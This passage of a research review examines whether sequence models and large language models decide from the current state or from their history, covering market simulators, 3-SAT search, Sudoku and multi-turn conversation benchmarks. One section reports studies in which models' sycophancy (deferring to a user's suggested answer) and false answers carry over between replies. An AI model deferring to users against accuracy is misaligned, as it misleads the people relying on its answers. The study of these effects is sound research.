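The history-level distance here is 0.385. With only two histories, each forecast's distance from the average is half the distance between the forecasts, so the two forecasts are 0.77 apart and the largest possible history-level distance is 0.5. A trader who relied on this model would have quite different expectations for the same market, depending on events that no longer matter.

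The example is far from typical for the models trained on random sequences, as their averages show.

| Model | Compression | Distance, next event | Next two events | Next three events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequences | 61.1% | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Random, averaging 20 events | 42.0% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Random, averaging 50 events | 48.0% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| State-only baseline | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

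The transformer with the best compression score has by far the largest history-level distance. It was trained on sequences averaging only five events, so its continuations are probably short and have fewer chances to fail. Random histories also inflate its distance because they differ from its training data.

The random-sequence models fail the compression test in more than half of the states, but changing the history shifts an average of only 6% or 7% of the probability for the next event. This is still an error, because the market has no memory, but it is much smaller than the compression scores suggest.

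The distance grows with the forecast horizon. Some growth is unavoidable, because two forecasts that differ on the next event must differ at least as much on any longer sequence that begins with it. The kernel-level distance also grew, rising from 0.11 for one event to 0.28 for three in the model trained on sequences averaging 20 events.

### Spurious patterns and larger markets

Random scatter between histories would be less of a problem for a forecaster than a consistent bias. To look for bias, Chen and Glasserman subtracted the true expected share of a type of event from the model's expected share, then tried to predict this error from four features of the current book and six features of the history, such as the share of past events that were buy orders. They repeated this for four types of event and three forecast horizons.

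For the model trained on sequences averaging 20 events, at least one feature of the history was statistically significant in eight of the twelve regressions. With six features tested at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about three such regressions if the tests were independent. Many of the effects also remained significant under a stricter correction for multiple tests. For example, after a history with many buy orders, the model predicted too few further buy orders, as if buying pressure tends to reverse, which it does not do in the simulation.

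In larger markets the dependence on history was stronger. The figures below are for models trained on random sequences averaging 20 events.

| Possible states | Compression | Distance, next event | Next three events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 756 | 42.0% | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 8,281 | 29.0% | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 41,553 | 23.0% | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The researchers doubled the training data for the second market and tripled it for the third, but the number of states grew 11-fold and 55-fold, so the models saw each state far less often. More data might reduce the effect. But the baseline scored at least 99.8% for compression in both larger markets, so a shortage of data doesn't fully explain the transformers' errors.

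Chen and Glasserman add that the random-sequence models did well on the probe, detour and distinction tests. Like the random-walk taxi model, these models encode the state, separate different states and handle moderate disruption, but their predictions still depend partly on the path. In the market, this dependence appears even with histories like those in the training data, so unusually long trips can't be the whole explanation.

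### Learning a new task from a few examples

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model treats equal states alike after fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples for a new task. Its inductive-bias probe gives every state a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tunes the model on a few labelled histories, and records the labels the model predicts for other histories. The probe repeats this with many random labellings.

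If the model generalises from the state, it should always give the same label to two histories that lead to the same state, whatever the labelling. It should not consistently give the same label to histories that lead to different states. The probe has a score for each requirement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

The researchers used games of Othello and a simple world in which a walker moves along a line of five positions.

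| Model | Line, same state | Line, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained on sequences | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM), trained on sequences | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

Before fine-tuning, the trained models' top predictions were always legal on the line and legal about 90% of the time in Othello. But this initial training did not make the transformer more likely to treat equal Othello boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. One reason is that the fine-tuned models tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to write out the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves.

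This is consistent with the compression score of 0.98 for the random-game Othello model, which measures only which moves the model accepts, while a random label can depend on any detail of the board. A network may use the board to find legal moves and still learn a new task partly from features of the history. Models with better scores on the probe also did better on three realistic new tasks, such as deciding which colour has more discs. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations. They see this as an advantage, because a model that confuses two such intersections will usually still make a legal turn.

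Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits, which it did almost perfectly. The state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When they fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force, its predictions implied a different, meaningless law for each sample of solar systems.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the format of the input. The original model split each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so it had to learn during training which positions were close together. They used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training and varied how many past positions the model could see. When the model saw only the last two positions, which are enough to determine the planet's position and velocity, the force could be read almost exactly from its activations (R² of about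 0.999). When it saw the last 100, the force could be read less precisely (about 0.9), but the shape of the whole elliptical orbit could be read almost exactly.

The model with the longer history also predicted future positions more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating the force from two. The longer history therefore helped on the original task, even though two exact positions determine the future. They did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so their results don't show whether it would help or harm performance on a new task.

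### The same evidence in two forms

Most of the results above come from small models trained from scratch on a single kind of sequence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs a related test on nine general-purpose models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters. It describes 64 coin tosses either as a full record or as the total numbers of heads and tails. Both forms support the same belief about the coin, since the order of the tosses is irrelevant.

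The researchers then added 16 new tosses and measured how far the model's estimate moved. From that change, they calculated how many tosses the model counted the old evidence as. Suppose the first 64 tosses gave 32 heads and the next 16 gave 12. By Bayes' rule, starting with every bias equally likely, the estimated chance of heads should rise from 0.50 to 0.55. The estimate would rise to 0.65 if the model counted the old evidence as only 9 tosses, and to 0.52 if the model counted it as 151.

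Across the nine models, the 64 tosses counted as between 20 and 53 tosses when given as a full record and between 9 and 151 when given as totals. The correct value was 64, and the largest models came no closer to it than the smallest. In five of the six models that could be examined more closely, the two forms led to different changes even when the estimates had matched beforehand. Equal current predictions therefore did not guarantee equal later ones, which is the same reason the compression test covers more than the next token. This comparison changes the form of the evidence rather than the order of events, so it doesn't measure the same thing as swapping two routes to one intersection, but it shows that large pretrained models can also respond differently to texts that should support the same belief.

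## Swapping and removing the history in search problems

Unlike a taxi model, which only has to continue a route, a program that searches for a solution also has to decide when to abandon a line of attempts. The right decision depends only on the current state of the search. Phua and colleagues tested whether a small transformer makes that decision from the current state. They compared its choices when different histories led to the same state, then removed the history and counted how many puzzles it could still solve.

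### A search with three variables

Most of the experiments use 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. The solver has to make each variable true or false so that every clause on a list holds. A clause joins up to three conditions with "or", so it holds if at least one of them is true. A small example has three variables and four clauses:

1. v₁ or v₂ or v₃
2. (not v₁) or (not v₂)
3. (not v₁) or v₂ or (not v₃)
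4. v₁ or (not v₂) or (not v₃)

The solver first guesses that v₁ is true. Clause 2 then forces v₂ to be false, so the solver sets it without guessing, a step called unit propagation. It next guesses that v₃ is true. This makes all three conditions in clause 3 false, so the solver backtracks and makes v₃ false, which satisfies all four clauses. Complete propagation would have made v₃ false immediately after v₂, since clause 3 left no alternative, but the example omits this step, presumably to show a contradiction. The puzzle has two other solutions, one in which only v₂ is true and one in which only v₃ is.

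Once a clause has failed, no further choices can repair it, whatever the solver did earlier. Other dead ends are harder to recognise because no clause has failed yet, even though every continuation will eventually fail. Phua and colleagues focus on the easier kind. A model should backtrack if propagation has exposed a contradiction and continue if it hasn't.

### What the model has to decide

The transformer chooses the next variable and its value, or signals that the search should backtrack. Conventional software carries out the propagation, finds any failed clause, writes a description of the new state, and works out how far back to go after a contradiction.

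Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, proved that a specially constructed transformer can decide 3-SAT without such help if it writes out its deductions and backtracking. But the trained models in these experiments solved almost no problems when they had to do the propagation themselves.

The main model has about 6 million parameters and learned from 5,000 full solver records, which contain about 150,000 decisions. Each puzzle had 50 variables and 200 clauses. Every step in a record describes the current state, so the model never needs the earlier steps to determine it. Phua and colleagues tested five separately trained copies on 200 new puzzles, each built around a known solution.

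These puzzles are easy for conventional methods. A program that picked variables and values at random, and backtracked only at contradictions, solved all of them with the same software, so a low score can't be due to their difficulty.

### Transplanting a history

The history transplant works as follows:

1. Run the search many times with some random choices, so that it takes different paths.
2. Find two runs that reach the same canonical state. Both or neither must have an exposed contradiction, and the same number of guesses must be in force.
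3. Give the model each history followed by the same canonical text for that state, and record its probabilities for the next action.
4. Compare the two sets of probabilities.

Two matched runs may have made their guesses in different orders. The order can affect how far back the search should go after a contradiction, but the software determines that, so the comparison is still fair.

Swapping one history for another left the ordinary model's most probable action unchanged in 71.4% of 28,420 pairs. In the same test on graph colouring, where the solver gives each node of a network one of four colours and linked nodes must have different colours, the most probable action was unchanged in 89.1% of 458 pairs.

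They also measured how far the probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions P₁ and P₂ over actions a, this is

Σ_a P₁(a) · ln(P₁(a) / P₂(a)).

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, so the researchers used a symmetric version that includes both directions. If a model has two options and its probability for one of them falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the divergence is 0.83 in each direction. The average was 1.26 for 3-SAT and 0.16 for colouring. The 3-SAT average suggests large changes in probability rather than flips between nearly tied options, although a few extreme pairs can greatly raise an average.

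Like the variance identity for swapped histories, the test can be run without knowing the right action, but its result depends on which histories the tester supplies. The training records came from a solver with fixed rules, while the random runs take paths that this solver might never take. The model might be more consistent on histories closer to its training data.

### Choosing a different variable is often harmless

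A search can usually continue in several good ways. In the three-variable puzzle, the solver could begin by setting any variable to true or false, and all six first moves can lead to a solution. A model that chose v₁ after one history and v₂ after another would be history-dependent, but neither choice would be a mistake.

The history might help a model predict the next variable. Some solvers favour variables that recently appeared in contradictions, and a model that imitates such a solver should take earlier steps into account. But history features added little to a linear classifier's accuracy on these puzzles, so the history's predictive value probably explains only a small part of the disagreement.

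The ordinary model failed some puzzles because it branched poorly. When Phua and colleagues replaced its backtracking decisions with those of a perfect checker, its solve rate with the full record rose from 16.5% to only 46.3%. Since the checker detected every dead end, the remaining failures must come from the model's choice of variables and values. The researchers attribute these poor choices to history dependence as well, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause, because a model can also choose badly from the current state. Results also varied greatly across the five copies, with a standard deviation of 38 points.

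### Testing only the decision to backtrack

One benchmark avoids the problem of equally good variables by scoring only the choice between continuing and backtracking. It contains 1,314 states, each reached by at least two histories, from 200 random runs on 3-SAT. Propagation had exposed a contradiction in 113 of the states, and the other 1,201 counted as cases for continuing. Every model is tested on the same states, so no model can make the test easier by steering towards simple ones.

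At each state, the model's backtracking probability is

p = P(backtrack) / [P(backtrack) + Σ P(a)],

where the sum covers every action a that would continue the search. The benchmark counts a missed contradiction if p is at most 0.5 when the model should backtrack, and a wrong backtrack if p is above 0.5 when it should continue.

Another measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on this cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen state with a contradiction gets a higher p than a randomly chosen state without one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

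The ordinary model was tested twice, once with the full history in its input, as in training (cumulative inference), and once with only the problem and the current state (state-rebuilt inference).

| Measure | 3-SAT, with history | 3-SAT, without | Colouring, with history | Colouring, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.944 | 0.772 | 0.987 | 0.880 |
| Missed contradictions | 51.0% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
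| Wrong backtracks | 2.9% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

A model that decided only from the current state would score the same with or without the history. On 3-SAT, the tested model recognised about half of the contradictions with the history and about one in seventy without it.

Removing the history hardly changed the rate of wrong backtracks, but they went from a minority of all backtracks to nearly all of them. Applied to the 1,314 states, the average rates correspond to about 55 correct and 35 wrong backtracks with history, and about 2 correct and 32 wrong without it.

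In the colouring problems, the model with the history missed every contradiction under the 0.5 cutoff, yet its AUROC was almost perfect. It gave nearly all the states that needed backtracking a higher backtracking probability than the other states, but never above 0.5. Suppose backtracking has a probability of 0.4 and ten possible continuations have 0.06 each. The benchmark counts a miss, although software that picks the most probable action would backtrack. The fall in AUROC is therefore better evidence than the rise in missed contradictions.

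### Solving puzzles with and without the history

The benchmark scores one decision at a time, but solving a puzzle takes a series of decisions, and each one affects which states the model reaches next.

| Model | Input at each step | Solved | Solved with random variable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on full records | Full record | 16.5% | not tested |
| Transformer trained on full records | Problem and current state | 4.8% | 4.0% |
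| Small network trained on state features | Current state | 99.2% | 100.0% |

Removing the history cut the transformer's already low solve rate by more than two thirds. The starting rate is uncertain because it varied across the five copies, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points. On three further sets of 200 puzzles, the same copies solved an average of 21.7% with the history and 4.3% without it, so the drop doesn't depend on one set of puzzles.

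The small network's score confirms that the current state contains enough information to solve the puzzles. The network did just as well with randomly chosen variables, so a poor choice of variables alone can't explain the transformer's failure in the same setting.

With the full history, 46.7% of the transformer's runs used up their token limit. Without the history, none did, and about 95% stopped early without a solution. In a smaller version with 30 variables, every run that stopped this way had wrongly concluded that the puzzle had no solution. If the same is true here, the model was discarding good branches until no branches remained.

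Raising the token limit did not help in two other domains. On colouring problems with 30 nodes, the ordinary model solved 68.5% with a limit of either 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. In Blocks World, a planning task about stacking blocks, it solved 12% at both limits tested. It never backtracked there and had a repeat rate of 33%, which resembles how some agents retry a failed command that is still in their context.

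### How wrong backtracks compound

A wrong backtrack does more harm than a missed dead end. After missing a dead end, the solver wastes time on a branch that can't succeed, but the solution is still available elsewhere. A wrong backtrack removes a branch that contains a solution, and the solver never returns to it.

Suppose a path to a solution passes through M decisions at which the model might wrongly backtrack. Let α_j be the probability of a wrong backtrack at decision j if there has been none so far. The path survives only if the model gets every one of these decisions right, so the probabilities multiply:

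Pr(path survives) = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_M).

If every α_j equals α, this is (1 − α)^M. At a rate of 0.05 over 20 decisions, the path's survival probability is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. For a path to have an even chance of surviving, the rate must stay below about 3.4% for 20 decisions and 0.7% for 100.

Phua and colleagues measured the effect by replacing the model's verdicts with a perfect checker's and then randomly reversing some.

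| Rate of wrong backtracks | One path of 20 decisions survives | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 96.0% |
| 0.10 | 12% | 88.6% |
| 0.20 | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| 0.30 | 0.08% | 17.4% |
| 0.40 | 0.004% | 3.5% |

The solver did much better than the single-path formula predicts because most puzzles have more than one path to a solution. In the three-variable puzzle, a wrong backtrack after setting v₁ to true loses one solution, but two others remain with v₁ false. If there are R independent paths, the probability that at least one survives is

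1 − [1 − (1 − α)^M]^R.

For example, four paths of eight decisions each would give 89%, 52% and 21% at rates of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, close to the measurements. This is only a rough equivalent because real paths share many of their early decisions. The researchers fitted a curve of this form to their results and got an R² of 0.996.

Reversing verdicts the other way, so that the checker missed up to half of the dead ends, did not reduce the number of puzzles solved. But the solver in this experiment could still backtrack once propagation exposed a contradiction, a protection that a model lacks if it has to recognise exposed contradictions itself. Missing dead ends can also use up the available time. A solver that reacted only to exposed contradictions solved 50.8% of puzzles, averaging 518 backtracks per solved puzzle. With a perfect checker to look ahead, it solved all of them, averaging 1.9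 backtracks.

These results make the ordinary model's low solve rate harder to explain. Its wrong-backtrack rate on the benchmark was only 2.9%, and the artificial solver lost 1% to 4% of puzzles at error rates of 2% to 5%. The low solve rate may arise partly because the model's own choices lead it to states where it does worse than on the benchmark. In another experiment on 30-variable puzzles, a perfect helper picked the variables and the model decided only whether to backtrack. It backtracked wrongly 30.7% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 35.9 points, so some copies of the model must have backtracked wrongly very often and others hardly at all. On colouring, the average was 34.3% and the copies barely differed.

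### Missing history or unfamiliar input

Removing the history takes away information that the model may rely on and also produces a text unlike any in the training data. In a training record, the first step after the problem describes a search that has just begun. In state-rebuilt inference, a half-finished search appears there instead. A model that had learned never to backtrack at the first step would then miss nearly every contradiction, which is roughly what happened. Such a model would be relying on its position in the record and might not use the contents of the earlier steps at all.

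Both texts in the transplant test include a history, so a missing history can't explain its result. But two runs can reach the same state after different numbers of steps, which puts the description of the current state at a different position in the text, and position alone might affect the prediction.

In a padding control, Phua and colleagues retrained the models on only the first eight steps of each record. They then took new states from that early part of the search, inserted three steps from unrelated puzzles between the problem and the current state, and checked whether the model still chose the same variable. The ordinary model almost never did, even when the position numbers restarted at each step, so the changed position can't be the main cause of the different choices. A version of the model that could not attend to earlier steps made the same choice in all 1,800 trials when the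 position numbers restarted.

The padding control shows that the contents of earlier steps affect the model's choice of variable, but it is weaker evidence of how the model handles real histories. In training, every earlier step belonged to the current puzzle, so nothing taught the model to ignore steps from another one. The padded text also isn't a state-equivalent history of the search, since no search could have produced it. The transplant test, where disagreement was much lower at 28.6%, better indicates what happens when one plausible history replaces another.

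Two further results make it unlikely that the model fails without its history only because the short input is unlike its training data. A transformer of the same design solved 93.0% of puzzles from the current state alone after training on 100,000 single states. Randomly deleting earlier steps during training should also prepare a model for missing history, but a model trained this way still solved only 3.8% of puzzles without it.

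So the ordinary model's choice of action depends on the contents of its history. The evidence is less direct for the decision to backtrack, because the fall in AUROC from 0.944 to 0.772 may reflect both the loss of useful cues and the effect of an unfamiliar layout. Separating these causes matters for explaining the failure, but it matters less to someone who runs such a model in software that trims old steps to save space, because the model will miss contradictions in either case.

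### Search models trained on more varied paths

The records above all came from a solver with fixed rules. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on Sudoku records from a solver that randomly chose the order in which it filled in forced digits, the cell it guessed at and the digit it tried first. The records listed only digit placements and markers for starting or abandoning a guess, with no description of the board. The model solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

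Linear probes identified the digit in a given cell only about 80% of the time, but in the middle layers they detected with perfect accuracy whether a digit was already present in each row, column and 3×3 box. These facts determine where a digit may go, and a cell's contents matter only through them. Probing for cell contents alone would therefore have underestimated what the network computes.

The researchers then edited the model's activations to indicate that the digit it was about to place was already in that cell's row, column and box. The model's top choice changed in 99% of 300 cases. After edits in the third and fourth layers, the new choice was still a legal placement on the real board about three quarters of the time. The model therefore uses information about which digits are already in each row, column and box to choose its moves.

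Varied paths may partly explain the Sudoku model's better result, as they may for the Othello model trained on random games. But the Sudoku model also trained on 2.7 million puzzles, 540 times as many as the 3-SAT model. Kniazev and Fijalkow also did not compare different histories of the same board, so the model could use the state and still be affected by the path, as the random-walk taxi model is.

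*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) studied larger models that had already learned from ordinary text. It used Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes to marked squares) and Futoshiki (filling a grid so that no digit repeats in a row or column and all the inequality signs hold). One version of each model read all the states and actions so far, ending with the current state, and another read only the current state. Both were trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each solved puzzle. The models had to give their next action without any written reasoning.

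| Puzzle | Qwen3-4B, full history | Qwen3-4B, current state | Qwen2.5-3B, full history | Qwen2.5-3B, current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 91.1% | 97.1% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Sokoban | 57.4% | 76.1% | 43.6% | 89.7% |
| Futoshiki | 44.4% | 75.0% | 67.4% | 79.8% |

Each model was trained and tested on the same kind of input, so an unfamiliar format can't explain these differences. The full history contained everything in the shorter input, yet the models that read it did worse in all six comparisons. On puzzles harder than those in training, the models that read only the current state did better in five of six comparisons.

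These models nevertheless relied on their history much less than the 3-SAT model did. A model trained on full histories retained a substantial part of its accuracy when Yuan and Xie gave it only the current state, but its accuracy collapsed when they removed the current state. Reinforcement learning may explain some of the contrast. A model that learns from its own attempts is trained on histories full of its own mistakes, and it gets no reward for following a cue that held only in an expert's records.

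The scores from before reinforcement learning fit this explanation. After a short stage of imitating correct solutions, the versions with full histories scored slightly higher in five of the six comparisons. The history became a clear disadvantage only once the models started learning from their own attempts.

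## Full transcripts compared with statements of the current state

Yuan and Xie trained separate versions of each model for full histories and for current states, but most people use a general-purpose language model without further training and give it whatever transcript has built up. To measure how much the transcript worsens the answers, a tester can ask the same question twice, once after the full transcript and once after a snapshot that states the current situation directly. On long tasks, large models often answer much better from the snapshot, but it is harder to establish why.

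Suppose an assistant tracks a shop's stock through forty deliveries and sales, then gives a wrong total. It may have miscalculated, used an old total from the transcript, or copied a mistake from one of its earlier replies. Replacing the transcript with a snapshot of the current stock removes the calculation, the old totals, the earlier replies and most of the text all at once, so a better answer from the snapshot is consistent with all three explanations. To tell them apart, a tester has to change one of these factors while keeping the state the same.

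### Tasks revealed over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split single-message tasks into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one per turn. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asked how long Jay would need to get ready for a snowball fight, then revealed in later messages how many snowballs he could make in an hour, how many he wanted and how fast they melted. Fifteen models averaged about 90% when the first message contained the whole instruction and 65% when it came in pieces. Scores dropped even in two-turn conversations.

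By the last message, the user has supplied the same facts whether in one message or several, so the state is the same. To check whether the rewording itself affected performance, Laban and colleagues also gave models all the pieces together as a bulleted list. Over several turns, the models' best attempts at a task got only a little worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. Laban and colleagues attribute much of this to premature answers, in which a model guesses the missing details, proposes a complete solution and then relies on it too heavily when new facts arrive. But the longer conversation also scatters the facts, so the comparison can't show how much harm the model's own replies do.

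Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested the replies more directly on 48 of the same arithmetic problems. If u₁, u₂, … are the user's messages and r₁, r₂, … the model's replies, one condition gave the model

u₁, r₁, u₂, r₂, …, u_t

and the other gave it only

u₁, u₂, …, u_t.

| Model | Solved with its own replies | Solved without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 of 48 | 43 of 48 |
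| Llama-4 Scout | 41 of 48 | 46 of 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 48 | 17 of 48 |

This design holds the state fixed, because the user's messages determine the answer and are identical in both conditions. The two inputs still differ in length and in the position of each message, so the content of the replies may not account for the whole effect. All three models are old, and the difference for Llama-4 Scout could be due to chance. Mistral-7B often kept saying it needed more information after the last piece had arrived, much like the copycat car that keeps braking after the light turns green.

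### Errors and habits that carry over

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) deliberately put mistakes into the transcript. Their task needs no planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words with a number for each. On each turn, the model is given one word, adds that word's number to a running total, and replies with only the new total.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, its chance of a perfect run falls to one half after

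ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps, or 69 steps for p = 0.99. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models in this experiment, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its chance of a perfect run fell below one half within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on, so a constant error rate doesn't explain the result.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the models' past replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no wrong totals, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, although the number of turns stayed the same. The wrong totals affected larger models at least as much as smaller ones, but did not affect models that reasoned in writing before answering.

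These transcripts don't all end in the same state, because a wrong total changes the number the model must add to. The researchers scored only whether the model added the right amount to the previous total, so the model still had the same kind of sum to do in each transcript. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is training to predict likely text. If a text contains repeated addition errors, the next sum is probably wrong too. The model's wrong total may therefore be a reasonable prediction of the text, even though it doesn't help someone who wants the correct total.

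Other kinds of behaviour may carry over in the same way. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, simulated conversations made up of separate questions and recorded whether each reply contained a false answer, a refusal or sycophancy (deferring to the user's suggestion). For a behaviour b, they added the probability of b after a reply with b to the probability of no b after a reply without it. The sum is 1 if the previous reply makes no difference. Subtracting 1 gives

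Pr(b | b before) − Pr(b | no b before),

which the table shows in percentage points. The first column of figures is an average over three open-weight models.

| Behaviour and question set | Three open models | Llama-3.1-8B, same question | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, Natural Questions | 13 | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| False answers, TriviaQA | 12 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Refusals, SORRY-Bench | 57 | 17 | not tested | not tested |
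| Refusals, Do-Not-Answer | 59 | 5 | not tested | not tested |
| Sycophancy, user suggests the right answer | 33 | 20 | 23 | 40 |
| Sycophancy, user suggests a wrong answer | 14 | 13 | 5 | −1 |

The researchers placed similar questions next to each other, so neighbouring replies could match because the questions were similar. The "same question" column removes this problem by comparing replies to one question after different earlier behaviour. Most of the apparent carry-over of refusals disappears in that column, although the columns cover different models and questions. Carry-over also weakened when the researchers shuffled the topics, which could happen whether similar questions or earlier behaviour caused it. They did not run the same-question test on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, so the figures for those models may partly reflect the order of the questions. Some carry-over of refusals may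 be sensible, since a string of harmful requests is evidence about what the user wants.

### A hundred turns with a verified summary

In a second study, Şenol tested much longer conversations. The benchmark, CDR-Stream, consists of 100-turn dialogues about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory containers or project milestones. Each turn reports some events and asks a question with one exact answer. The model read either the whole dialogue, including its own earlier replies, or the latest message with a correct summary of the current state, computed by a separate program.

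| Model | Dialogue, turns 1–5 | Dialogue, turns 6–20 | Dialogue, turns 21–100 | Summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Harder questions don't explain the drop in accuracy. In dialogues whose questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full dialogue and 82% to 86% with the summary.

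Both prompts in each pair describe the same state, but the summary is much shorter (a few hundred tokens by turn 100, compared with tens of thousands), omits the model's replies, and supplies a state that the model would otherwise have to compute. Unlike the first study, this one had no condition with only the user's messages, so the large gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

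The failure would be hard to notice in use, even for an operator who checked whether the model gave consistent answers. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, repeated samples of the same reply became slightly more alike in wording, and their answers still agreed 64% of the time, compared with 79% at the start.

Şenol set the difficulty so that each model answered some single-turn questions correctly and missed others. This method didn't work for a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, because it did too well on even the hardest questions. These results therefore don't show whether stronger models would collapse at the same point.

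### Tracing an item through 2,048 operations

Stronger models do show a large gap when the history is very long and each step depends on earlier ones. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, built a benchmark called CICM, short for Controlled In-Context Memory. Its hardest tasks are logs from an imaginary warehouse or software-release system, in which sixteen slots hold one numbered item each. An operation such as

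cycle [S01, S03, S06, S13]

moves the item in S01 to S03, the one in S03 to S06, the one in S06 to S13 and the one in S13 back to S01. Aborted operations and those in a test environment change nothing.

The prompt contains the rules, the starting contents and all 2,048 operations, followed by a question about what one slot now holds. The snapshot version contains the final contents and the same question. Both models could reason at length before answering.

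| Model | Full log | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

In nine of its 22 failures, Opus reached the 128,000-token limit without answering. In the other 13, it gave a wrong item, and Guo and colleagues report that each of these items had been in the queried slot earlier. This is weak evidence that the model chose an outdated value, because almost any wrong answer in these logs would fit that description. In one log, the correct item moved about once every seven operations. At that rate, a slot changes its contents about 280 times, and with only 16 items in circulation, nearly all of them will have passed through it.

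A slip in calculation is the more likely cause. In that log, Opus worked backwards from the queried slot and traced 210 moves correctly, then went to the wrong slot at operation 514. Even rare slips are enough to produce the overall scores. If a full trace takes 280 steps and errors are independent, a model that gets 99.8% of steps right completes the trace without error 57% of the time, close to Opus's 18 correct answers out of the 31 it finished. At 99.5% accuracy per step, this falls to 25%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

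Small checks on four other logs support this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol got all four wrong in their original form, but got all four right in each of the following versions:

- the researchers cancelled every operation, without changing the length of the log;
- they cancelled only the operations that didn't affect the answer;
- they inserted a correct list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations, and left the earlier log in place.

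So neither length nor the presence of an outdated record is enough by itself to cause the failures. The newer models that fell to chance on StateBench's longest lists of swaps probably had a similar difficulty.

Another CICM test changes only where the log describes each operation, keeping the final state and the sequence of effective operations the same. In one version of each 1,024-line log, some operations are pending and take effect only if a line up to 400 lines later confirms them. In the other version, the log gives each operation in full on the line where it takes effect. Opus answered 12 of 17 questions correctly with pending operations, 16 of 17 without them, and all 17 from snapshots. It failed on five logs only in the pending version and on one log only in the other, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.22). If the difference is real, it looks like aliasing, since the pending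 version scatters the facts about each operation.

### Longer histories that lead to different states

Models from a few years ago lost track much sooner. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) described three people in a line who swapped places, then asked whether one was to the left or right of another. GPT-3.5 answered correctly 95% of the time before any swaps and 48% after two, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o answered correctly at least 96% of the time for every number of swaps from one to ten.

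*Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests recent models on a much harder problem. Each prompt contains a grid of about 250 cells, the rules for one type of operation and a list of up to 64 events. The operations include reflecting a region, recolouring connected cells and moving objects until something blocks them. An answer counts as correct only if every cell of the final grid is right.

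| Events | GPT-5.6 Sol, correct | If errors simply compounded | Claude 5 Sonnet, correct | Claude 5 Sonnet, invalid or empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 71% | 1% |
| 8 | 76% | 68% | 47% | 2% |
| 16 | 45% | 46% | 32% | 10% |
| 32 | 30% | 21% | 18% | 29% |
| 64 | 13% | 5% | 7% | 70% |

The row for zero events shows that the models can read a grid and write it out in the required format. This isn't a snapshot test, because the prompt contains the starting grid and the benchmark never gives a model the final grid. Each longer list of events also produces a different final grid and takes more work to process. Grid-Bench therefore measures how well models compute a state, and can't show whether they respond differently to two histories of the same state.

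The middle column is GPT-5.6 Sol's one-event accuracy raised to the power of the number of events. Overall, GPT-5.6 Sol's measured accuracy falls no faster than this, so there is no evidence here that a longer record makes each further step harder. The comparison is rough because some operations are much easier than others and keep the average up. At 64 events, two of the eight types of operation accounted for 24 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 25 correct grids.

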